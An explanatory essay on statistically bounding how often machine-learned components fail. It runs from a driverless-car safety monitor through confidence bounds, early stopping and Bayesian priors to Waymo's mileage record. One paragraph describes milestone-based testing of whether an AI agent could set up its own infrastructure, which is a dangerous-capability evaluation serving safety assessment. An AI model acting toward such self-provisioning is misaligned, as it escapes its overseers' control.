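# Estimating from Test Data How Reliable a Machine-Learned Component Is, and How Far to Trust the Estimate

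## What is measured, and what it means to be confident in it

A machine-learned component is a part of a system that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Examples include an image classifier that sorts X-rays and the language model behind a customer-support service. Reliability assessment means estimating how often such a component will fail in use and deciding how far to trust the estimate. Engineers treat reliability as one part of dependability, the ability of a system to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. Safety is another part, and it differs from reliability because a component that makes frequent but harmless errors is unreliable without being dangerous.

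### Why testing carries more of the argument

With an ordinary program, a tester can check the code against a specification, and a reviewer can trace a requirement to the lines that implement it. A learned component has no such lines, and usually no complete specification either, since nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) adds that the tester does not know the expected output for most inputs, which software engineers call the oracle problem, and that the component's behaviour depends on training data that tests of the code never touch. Shaw (2026) argues in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that because generative AI has a statistical foundation, assurances about its results can only be probabilistic. The contrast with ordinary software is partly one of degree. Engineers seldom prove conventional systems correct,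 as Shaw also points out, and mostly stop when the result is good enough for its purpose, but they can reason about the code along the way.

Understanding how a trained network works would not by itself show how often it fails, because the failure rate also depends on the inputs it receives in use. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of language models, long aimed at a full account of their mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has since moved substantially toward work that can help safety now or within 6 to 18 months. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more hopeful about such understanding, and offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters.

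### The failure probability per demand

The running example is a safety monitor in a driverless car, taken from Salako and Muhammad (2026), *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. The monitor checks each manoeuvre that the car's planning software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. In the paper's illustrative log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions, for instance dry daytime driving in a city. Two are false alarms, where the monitor intervenes unnecessarily. Two are missed dangers, where it allows a manoeuvre it should have stopped. The other 49,996 are correct.

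A *demand* is one occasion on which the component must respond. Here it is one decision by the monitor, however many camera and lidar readings feed into it. The unit is less obvious for a language model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) observes that settling a billing dispute may take several turns of conversation. The assessor then has to decide where the task begins and ends.

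A *failure* occurs when the component does not provide the service required of it, and the *oracle* is the procedure, human or automatic, that decides whether this happened. Salako and Muhammad use a rule fixed in advance as their oracle. Under this rule, the monitor should intervene exactly when going ahead with the proposed manoeuvre would violate a stated safety condition. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre, analysts can usually tell whether that was correct from what happens next on the road. If it brakes, they cannot observe what the manoeuvre would have led to and must reconstruct it from the data logged beforehand. The oracle can therefore be wrong, so the failures it identifies may differ from those that actually occurred.

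The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the demands and conditions that the component meets in use. Write π(x) for the probability of demand x under this profile, and let F(x) be 1 if the component fails on x and 0 if it does not. The failure probability per demand is then

$$p = \sum_{x} \pi(x)\,F(x)$$

In words, p is the sum of the frequencies of all the demands on which the component fails, which is the chance of failure on a random demand from real use. Where a component's output is partly random, as a language model's usually is, F(x) becomes the chance of failing on x and lies between 0 and 1. Engineers of safety systems call p the probability of failure on demand (pfd), Salako and Muhammad call it the probability of failure per classification (pfc), and Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness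 Evaluation*, call it the probability of misclassification per input (pmi).

### The denominator must match the claim

Four failures in 50,000 decisions is an observed proportion of 0.008%. This figure combines two kinds of failure with very different consequences, and someone who cares about crashes will want to count only the misses. Salako and Muhammad do not say how many of the 50,000 decisions involved real danger. If 500 did, the same log yields four proportions.

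| Kind of failure | Failures | Demands that count | Observed proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong decision | 4 | 50,000 | 0.008% |
| Missed danger, per decision | 2 | 50,000 | 0.004% |
| Missed danger, per real danger | 2 | 500 | 0.4% |
| False alarm, per harmless situation | 2 | 49,500 | 0.004% |

The two figures for missed dangers differ by a factor of a hundred, and both are correct. The first is the chance that the next decision will be a missed danger, whether or not there is a danger to miss. The second is the chance that the monitor will miss a danger when there is one, which is probably what a passenger would take "miss rate" to mean. The second figure is based on only 500 relevant demands, so there is much less evidence for it than one would expect from the size of the log. A monitor that never intervened would miss every danger but still be right in 99% of these 50,000 decisions.

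We can also apply the formula to the example by grouping the demands into harmless ones, which make up 99% of the profile, and dangerous ones, which make up 1%. If we treat the observed proportions as exact, p is 0.99 × 0.00404% + 0.01 × 0.4%, or 0.008%. If the same monitor is moved to a district where one decision in ten involves real danger, and it handles each kind of situation as well as before, p rises to about 0.044%, more than five times as much, although the software has not changed. For this reason Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, warns that talk of the reliability of a software product is loose, and that the phrase really means its reliability in a particular environment. A later section covers how an assessor finds out what the profile is, and what happens when the tests do not follow it.

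### Failures per hour, per mission and per demand

A probability of failure per demand suits a component that must act on separate occasions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the emergency shut-down system of a nuclear reactor as the standard example. They recommend a rate of failures over time for a system that controls a dangerous process continuously. If the system has a natural mission, such as a flight, the probability of completing it without failure may be a better measure still. For a telephone exchange, the share of time it is out of service matters most. Safety-related failures of flight-control electronics are most likely at take-off and landing, so Littlewood and Strigini suggest a requirement per flight instead of a rate per hour, which would spread the risk over the whole flight.

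Numbers in these different units cannot be compared directly. Littlewood cites a requirement of 10⁻³ failures per demand for the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, and a requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for aircraft flight control. If the reactor needed its protection system once a year, 10⁻³ per demand would come to one failure in a thousand years, or roughly 10⁻⁷ per hour. The aircraft requirement would then be about a hundred times stricter, rather than a million times, which is the ratio of the unconverted numbers.

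Multiplying the probability of failure per demand, p, by the number of demands per hour gives an hourly failure rate. The monitor's 0.008% amounts to about 0.29 wrong decisions an hour at one decision a second, and 2.9 at ten a second. If we also assume that failures are independent, the chance of completing a mission of n demands without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for the monitor is about 92% over 1,000 decisions and 45% over 10,000. These figures are not accident rates, because most wrong decisions by a monitor do not end in a collision. Salako and Muhammad state that their examples do not yet connect failures per classification to the safety of the whole vehicle.

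### Finding faults and estimating reliability

People test software for two easily confused purposes, which Zhao calls debug testing and acceptance testing. In debug testing, the tester looks for failures so that developers can remove their causes, and therefore deliberately picks hard or suspicious cases. In acceptance testing, the tester wants to know how often the component will fail on the demands it meets in service. A component that almost never fails in use may fail a third of the tests in a good debugging suite, so the proportion of failed tests does not estimate p unless the assessor corrects for how the cases were chosen.

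Counting faults does not help either, because faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. The classic evidence is Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, whose table Littlewood reprints. Adams sorted the faults into eight classes by the mean time each would take to cause a failure. In every product, about a third of the faults (31% to 34%) fell into the rarest class, with a mean time of 60,000 months of use, or 5,000 years. The most active class, with a mean time of 19 months, held about 1% of the faults or fewer. For the first product in the table, multiplying each class's share of the faults by its failure rate shows that the rarest class accounts for less than 1% of the failures users would see. The 1.9% of faults that cause a failure at least once in five years, on average, account for about two thirds. Removing hundreds of the rarest faults could therefore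 improve reliability much less than removing a handful of the most active ones.

Accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed public set of test tasks with a scoring rule, raises a similar difficulty. A score of 95% corresponds to a failure probability of 5% only if the benchmark's tasks appear in the same proportions as in actual use and the scoring rule marks as wrong exactly what the user would consider a failure. Many benchmarks meet neither condition, since their makers chose difficult tasks to tell good models from better ones. Zhao considers such a benchmark closer to debug testing, though its results can support a reliability claim if someone justifies the link to actual use.

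### Chance, ignorance and the two numbers in a claim

Software does not wear out, and a program that has failed once on a given input, in a given state, will fail on it again until someone removes the fault. But nobody knows when such an input will next arrive, and Littlewood argues that this uncertainty is enough to make a probabilistic treatment unavoidable. The same holds for a learned component whose parameters no longer change.

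This uncertainty about the next demand is due to chance, and it would remain even if the assessor knew p exactly, just as the next toss of a coin known to be fair is still unpredictable. The assessor is also uncertain about p itself, which is a single number for a fixed component and a fixed operational profile. More testing reduces this second uncertainty but not the first. Four failures in 50,000 decisions suggest that p is 0.008%, but a monitor with twice that failure probability would still fail four times or fewer in a log of that length about one time in ten, if its decisions were independent.

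A reliability claim therefore needs two numbers: a bound that the failure probability is said not to exceed, and the confidence that the bound holds. Zhao's example for a customer-support model is to accept the service only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure, per billing-dispute conversation, is below 2.5%. The threshold is hypothetical, but the claim has the right form because it specifies the users, the demand and the failure as well as the two numbers. The 95% describes the strength of the evidence that the service meets the 2.5% limit, so it does not mean that the service works 95% of the time. From the same test results, an assessor can claim a tighter bound with less confidence or a looser bound with more, so a bound quoted without its confidence is incomplete. In engineering, *assurance* means justified confidence of this kind, and *Towards Quantification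 of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) accordingly uses the uncertainty in a measure to express how much assurance there is. The next section computes such bounds and explains what the 95% means in the two main schools of statistics.

Many learned components also attach a confidence score to each output. A classifier may label an image "pedestrian" with a score of 0.9, for example. *Score calibration* is agreement between such scores and how often the component is right, so that about 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are correct. *Assessment calibration* is agreement between the confidence that assessors state in their reliability claims and how often those claims prove true, so that about 95% of all bounds claimed at 95% confidence hold. Neither kind guarantees the other. A classifier that gives every answer a score of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time has perfectly calibrated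 scores but is useless for most purposes, and an assessor may correctly bound a component's failure rate while ignoring its scores. Assessment calibration is also harder to check. A few thousand labelled images are enough to show whether a classifier's scores match its errors, but checking the assessors requires collecting many claims about many components and waiting for enough use to show which were true. For a claimed failure rate of one in a million, that can take a very long time.

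## From a count of failures to a bound, and how many tests a claim needs

Turning test results into a bound on p requires two assumptions. The tests must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no outcome influences another and every test demand comes at random from the operational profile. The oracle must also judge every output correctly. Real tests often break both assumptions, and later sections cover the consequences. Even when both assumptions hold, the number of tests limits what an assessor can claim.

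### When no test fails

Suppose the driverless car's safety monitor had made all 50,000 decisions correctly. That would not show that p is zero, since a monitor that fails once in a million decisions would pass 50,000 in a row about 95% of the time. It would, however, be evidence against larger values of p. A component passes one test with probability 1 − p and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

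$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996. For 50,000 decisions without a failure, the bound is 6 in 100,000. If p were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in that many decisions would have been less than 5%.

The formula also gives the number of tests that a claim needs. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, an assessor needs 299 tests with no failures. The number rises to 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%, so a limit ten times tighter needs about ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% needs only about 50% more tests, because the 3 in 3/n becomes 4.6.

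These figures are the minimum numbers of tests, and even a component that meets the claim can easily fail at least one. A component with a true failure probability of 0.05%, half the limit in a 0.1% claim, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. To have a 95% chance, a component would need a failure probability of about 1/58 of the limit.

Some claims concern a long series of attempts instead of a single demand. Developers who want to know whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure, may divide the task into milestones, start the agent several times at each one, and count its successes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a record with no successes supports. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the developers want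 to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that its probability of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts if every mistake sends the agent back to the start, so that it has to pass all four milestones in a row, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a mistake. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in deployment than from the prepared starting points, which the tests do not check.

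### When some tests fail

The same reasoning works when failures occur. The assessor now asks how large p could be before a result as good as the observed one, with k failures or fewer, becomes improbable. The number of failures in n independent tests follows the binomial distribution, so the 95% upper bound solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p_U^{\,j}\,(1-p_U)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. With k = 0 it reduces to the formula for a clean record. For larger k the equation can't be solved algebraically, but statistical software computes the bound directly as the 95% point of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the bound to decide whether to accept control software that a vendor delivers as a closed box.

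For small p, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer with less calculation. The probability of exactly j failures is close to e^(−λ) λʲ/j!, where λ = np is the expected number of failures. The bound on λ depends only on how many failures occurred, and dividing it by n gives the bound on p.

| Failures observed | Bound on expected failures (95%) | Tests needed to claim p < 0.1% at 95% | The same at 99% |
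|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4,740 | 6,640 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6,290 | 8,400 |
| 4 | 9.15 | 9,150 | 11,600 |

The monitor's actual log had four failures in 50,000 decisions. If 9.15 failures were expected, the chance of seeing four or fewer would be one in twenty, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.15/50,000, or about 1.8 in 10,000. The monitor missed two of an assumed 500 dangerous situations, which gives an upper bound of about 1.25% on the proportion missed, three times the observed value.

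The ratio of the bound to the estimate depends much more on the number of failures than on the number of tests. With four failures the bound is 2.3 times the estimate, and with a hundred it would be about 1.2 times. An assessor who plans for some failures is also less likely to reject a good component. The component with a true rate of 0.05% has a 52% chance of passing a test that permits four failures in 9,150 demands, compared with 22% for a test that permits none in 2,995.

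The method also gives a lower bound, which is zero whenever no test fails. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the interval to harmful outputs, lists this as a drawback because getting a positive lower bound requires a very large sample when harm is rare. This drawback matters much less for putting an upper limit on how often a model produces harmful text than for proving that it produces any.

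### Why the usual error bars break down near zero

Most published error bars do not come from the binomial distribution. They rest on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. For a proportion of failures p̂ in n tests, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat p \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends intervals of this kind for language-model evaluations, most of which reported scores without any measure of uncertainty at the time. Miller treats an evaluation's questions as a random draw from a much larger imagined set, and the error bar describes how far the score might be from the average over that set.

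If no test fails, p̂ and the width of the interval are both zero. For a component that passed all of its 20 tests, this would mean it can never fail, whereas the exact upper bound on its failure probability is 14%. With one, two or three failures, the interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a probability. For the monitor's two misses in 500 dangerous situations, it runs from −0.15% to 0.95%. An upper bound alone is also inaccurate. The normal approximation puts the monitor's overall failure rate below 1.5 in 10,000 at a nominal 95% confidence. But a monitor with exactly that rate would produce four failures or fewer about 15% of the time, so the real confidence is nearer 85%.

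Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to the method on these grounds. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each, with the model's true accuracy known, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, averaged over models with accuracies from 0 to 100%. Coverage was lower in smaller evaluations, and it is far lower when the true accuracy is near 0 or 100%. If a component's true failure rate is 1/n, there is a 37% chance that n tests contain no failure and the interval shrinks to the single point zero, so it can contain the true rate at most 63% of the time.

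The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Miller's recommendation is for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation when there are thousands. But thousands of tests don't make the approximation safe for a reliability claim, because it needs a reasonable number of failures. It fails for the monitor's log, which has 50,000 entries but only four failures.

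Researchers agree less on the replacement. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, which is an improved approximation, or a Bayesian interval, and consider Clopper–Pearson wider than necessary. GS and colleagues choose Clopper–Pearson because its coverage never drops below the stated level, whatever the true rate. Their reason seems the better one for safety claims. After n tests without a failure, the one-sided Wilson bound is about 2.7/n, but a component with exactly that failure rate would pass all n tests 6.7% of the time instead of 5%. The Wilson bound is therefore slightly too low, which makes the component look safer than the tests justify.

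### Stopping when the results look good

All the bounds so far assume that the tester fixed the number of tests beforehand, which few people like to do. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that benchmarks may contain thousands of questions and that evaluators may want to stop as soon as the estimate is accurate enough.

Suppose a tester wants to claim that p is below 0.1% and plans to stop after 2,995 tests if there are no failures. After one failure, the tester continues to about 4,740 tests, where the table above allows one. If a second failure has occurred by then, the tester continues to 6,290, and so on. Each stage would be valid at 95% if it were the only one. But a component whose failure probability is exactly 0.1%, and which therefore should not pass, gets another chance at every stage. Its chance of having passed is 5% at the original length,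 7.6% by the first extension, and nearly 12% by the fourth. If the tester never gives up, the component is certain to pass eventually.

Companies that compare two versions of a web page on live visitors know this problem well. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) reports 10,000 simulated comparisons in which both versions had a 10% success rate. When the simulated experimenter kept recalculating an ordinary test and stopped at the first significant result, the share of false discoveries climbed towards 100%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) finds that the rate of such errors can more than double its nominal level within 10,000 observations.

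Records with no failures are an exception. A tester may watch the results continuously and quote 3/n at any time, provided that the first failure ends the claim. The quoted bound can be too low only if the component has already survived a run of tests that it had less than a 5% chance of surviving, and continuing the run does not raise that chance. This protection is lost if the tester also allows claims after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore warn that a rule which can also certify after other results needs its own calibration.

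For the general case, statisticians use a *confidence sequence*. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines this as a series of intervals that is valid over an unlimited time. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true value, so the bounds are *anytime-valid*, meaning that the tester can stop at any point and for any reason.

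The simplest construction divides the permitted error probability among the looks at the data. If the tester plans ten looks, each can use a bound with an error probability of 0.5%, and the chance that any of the ten bounds is wrong is at most 5%. For an unlimited number of looks, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) assigns the nth look an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²). These probabilities sum to δ, the total permitted, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.

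A tighter method calculates the probability of the observed sequence of passes and failures under a candidate failure rate p, and the average of that probability over all rates from 0 to 1. If p is the true rate, the average divided by the probability under p has an expected value of 1 after any number of tests, and by Jean Ville's 1939 theorem this ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore discard every p for which the ratio is 20 or more.

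The price of this freedom depends heavily on the method, as the monitor's four failures in 50,000 decisions show.

| How the tester may stop | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| Only after 50,000 decisions, as planned | 1.8 in 10,000 |
| At any of ten planned looks | 2.5 in 10,000 |
| At any time, with the ratio method | 4.6 in 10,000 |
| At any time, with a Hoeffding-type sequence | 81 in 10,000 |

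The last row uses the formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026). Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance of a pass-or-fail result, which occurs at a failure rate of 50%, so it requires far more tests than necessary when failures are rare. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, avoid much of this excess with a sequence that adapts to the variance in the data. If the tester can name a few stopping points in advance, planned looks require even fewer tests.

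### The same record with a Beta prior

Bayesian statistics starts from a probability distribution for p, the prior, and updates it with the test results to give the posterior. The usual choice for pass-or-fail tests is a Beta distribution, because the posterior then has the same form. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and k of n tests fail,

$$p \mid \text{data} \;\sim\; \text{Beta}(a+k,\; b+n-k), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

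The numbers a and b therefore act like imaginary failures and successes that the assessor adds to the real ones. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, under which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n tests with no failures, the posterior probability that p is at most u is 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this to 95% gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is the classical formula with one extra test. For the monitor's four failures, the posterior is Beta(5, 49,997), and its 95% point is again about 1.8 in 10,000. For two misses in 500 dangers, the 95% point is again about 1.25%.

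The agreement comes from the uniform prior and does not hold in general. Another popular "neutral" prior, Beta(½, ½), turns 50,000 failure-free decisions into a bound of 3.8 in 100,000 instead of 6. An assessor who starts with Beta(1, 100,000) gets 2 in 100,000, but two thirds of the successes behind that figure come from the prior, not from testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) stresses that the conclusion is very sensitive to the prior when there are few or no failures. It proposes working from a partly specified prior, a method that the next section explains.

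### What "95%" means in the two approaches

In the classical approach, the failure rate p is a fixed unknown number, and the 95% describes how reliably the procedure gives a correct bound. If many assessors tested many components and each computed a Clopper–Pearson bound, at least 95% of the bounds would be correct. For a test with no failures, Zhao and colleagues explain that if p were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. In the Bayesian approach, p has a probability distribution, and 95% is the probability that this component's p lies below the bound, given the data and the prior. Bowyer and colleagues point out that people commonly misread the classical statement as the Bayesian one.

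Suppose developers submit 1,000 components, each to be tested on 2,995 demands, and the requirement is that p be below 0.1%. Ten of the components practically never fail, and the other 990 have a failure probability just above the limit. All ten good components pass the test without a failure, as do about 50 of the others, the 5% that the procedure allows. Only one in six of these 60 components meets the requirement, though all of them carry a "95% confidence" claim. The classical guarantee still holds, because it covers all 1,000 assessments and not just the 60 successful ones. A Bayesian who knew how rare good components were would have given a component that passed about a 17% probability of meeting the requirement, while one who used a uniform prior would have given it 95%, which is far too high.

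The approaches also treat early stopping differently. The posterior depends only on the numbers of passes and failures, so a Bayesian can stop at any time without changing the calculation. If the prior matches the population the components come from, 95% of the claims will be true whatever the stopping rule. Otherwise this is not guaranteed, and in the web-page simulations the Bayesian test with an uninformed prior did not keep false discoveries at 5% either. Littlewood and Strigini still prefer the Bayesian approach because it gives a single probability for an event of interest, such as a failure in the next thousand hours, while a classical bound concerns only a parameter. They add that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the assessor has very strong prior beliefs.

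### What a clean record predicts

Such a prediction is easy to derive. Start from the uniform prior and suppose that n demands have passed without failure. The probability that the next m demands also pass is (1 − p)ᵐ averaged over the posterior:

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^m\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

When m = n, this probability is almost exactly one half. For example, if the monitor makes one decision a second and has made 50,000 without a failure, it has run for about 14 hours. An assessor with no other information should give even odds that it will run another 14 hours without a failure. A 95% probability of completing a mission without a failure requires a failure-free test run about 19 times as long as the mission.

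A one-half chance of another 50,000 clean decisions is consistent with a 95% bound of 6 in 100,000, though it may look pessimistic beside it. The chance is only 5% if the failure probability equals the bound, and 100% if the failure probability is zero. The posterior covers the range in between, and averaging the chance over it gives one half.

Littlewood and Strigini derive the same result for continuous time. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the assessor's prior gives all failure rates equal weight, the probability that the system survives a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t).

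### Very low failure rates

Showing that a system meets the aviation requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take an impractically long test. To give even odds that the system will run for 10⁹ hours without failing, the assessor must first watch it run without failure for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. A classical 95% bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour needs three times as long. Yet the requirement is not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini note that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

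A more favourable prior does not solve the problem by itself. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who has seen 1,000 hours of failure-free running and wants to conclude that the system has a 50% chance of lasting 10⁶ hours. One of the least demanding priors they found that would justify this conclusion already gave the system a 45.8% chance of lasting that long before any testing. The assessor would have had to believe the conclusion from the start, and would need evidence other than the test to support that belief.

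Developers might hope to do better by fixing each fault as testing reveals it, then estimating the improved program's reliability from the lengthening intervals between failures. A model that makes this estimate is called a *reliability growth model*. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to failure data from testing a command-and-control system. Their table compares total test time with the mean time to failure the program had reached by then. Four of its ten rows are enough to show the trend.

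| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. This is probably because the most active faults cause failures first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. The table covers one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini report seeing the same pattern consistently in their work. The models also tend to assume that every repair succeeds, but a real repair can introduce a fault worse than the original.

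Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA, also in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They start from the binomial model and replace (1 − p)ⁿ with an exponential in time, which is accurate when p is small and n is large. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight then corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. A conventional life test runs until at least one unit fails. That would take more than a million years on average with a single copy, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

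Butler and Finelli also extended the reliability growth trends of six experimental programs to the required level. In one program, repairs had reduced the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008, and the requirement was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

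Redundancy reduces the testing a claim needs only if the assessor can assume that the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails once in a million inputs. If their failures are independent, two of them fail together only about three times in 10¹² inputs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program, run on a million test inputs, failed together much more often than independence would imply. Without that assumption, the assessor has to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

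Butler and Finelli show that the argument is weaker for systems that process few inputs an hour. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the same requirement needs over a million years of testing for a system with ten inputs a second, 32 years for one with a single input an hour, and 16 days for one with a single input a month. They set the slow systems aside because they were writing about real-time control, and they warn that judging the outputs usually takes longer than producing them. The exception for slow systems may matter more for learned components. A classifier can process stored images much faster than it meets new ones in service, so testing is often limited by the supply of correctly labelled, representative images rather than by running time.

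Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that each kind of evidence has its own limit, which varies with the system, the money available and the state of technology. Later writers often credited them with a fixed limit, such as the claim that no test can support a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny having proposed one and call it absurd to apply the same limit to every system. The 1993 article mentions 10⁻⁴ only as a guideline of the British nuclear industry. By 2011, fast and cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the simulator and the oracle mattered more than the number of tests. Littlewood and Strigini would now put more weight on how confident an assessor can be in a claim, and they regard a probabilistic argument that reveals low confidence as useful in itself.

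### Driverless miles

The best-known application of the clean-record bound to a learned system is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. It calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would have needed about twelve and a half years to drive that far. People often cited the figure to argue that road testing alone could not establish safety before launch.

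Driving that distance is now feasible. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles when Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports a total of 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. Waymo drove most of those miles while carrying the public, not in testing before launch.

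Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would give a 95% bound of 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo's record includes fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. One fatal crash raises the bound to about 1.8 per 100 million miles, and two raise it to 2.3. An assessor could reasonably leave out a crash in which the Waymo was stationary, but the human rate also counts deaths in crashes that involve blameless drivers, so a fair comparison has to apply the same rule to both.

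The same mileage supports a much stronger conclusion about injuries. Waymo's own analysis, quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), found 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 injury crashes where the human benchmark predicts about 1,030. Sampling error is small with that many crashes. If they are independent and the benchmark is exact, the 95% upper bound is about 209 crashes, still a reduction of roughly 80%. The benchmark is a larger source of uncertainty, because it has to describe human driving on the same roads. An independent study of about 50 million miles, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for people. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less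 often is therefore strong, but the mileage is still too small to show the same for deaths by counting deaths alone.

All these calculations treat the miles as one sample from one system, and they are not. Waymo changes its software and its operating areas as it goes. Suppose the cars drove n₁ miles under version 1 with failure rate p₁, n₂ miles under version 2 with rate p₂, and so on. The probability of a clean record is then approximately

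$$e^{-(n_1p_1+n_2p_2+\cdots)}$$

A record without failures therefore bounds the mileage-weighted average of the versions' failure rates at 3/n. The rate of the version now on the road is bounded only by that version's own miles. If ten versions had each driven a tenth of the 271 million miles without a death, the bound for the newest would be about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times looser than the pooled figure. The same holds for a language model whose provider updates it every few weeks.

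The pooled bound applies to the newest version if no update ever made the system worse, because the newest version's failure rate is then no higher than the average across versions. Zhao and colleagues discuss a related argument for cars. If a simple safety subsystem, built without machine learning, prevents most accidents whatever the learned part does, the overall accident rate may stay nearly constant through many updates. They accept this only as a first approximation, since retraining the learned part changes which mistakes the subsystem has to catch. They also mention an earlier statistical study in which accident rates appeared constant over time, but they don't think it is enough to justify assuming a constant rate. For larger changes, they estimate the rates before and after as two separate unknowns, and the old miles count as evidence about the new version only to the extent that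 the assessor can justify a link between the two rates.

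## Adding evidence from outside the tests

Supporting a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands takes roughly 3,000 failure-free tests. An assessor may have good reasons to think a component reliable before running any of them. The developers may have checked the design thoroughly, similar components may have a good record, or an earlier version may have worked for years. The classical bound cannot use this evidence, but Bayesian inference can include it in the prior if the assessor can express it as a probability.

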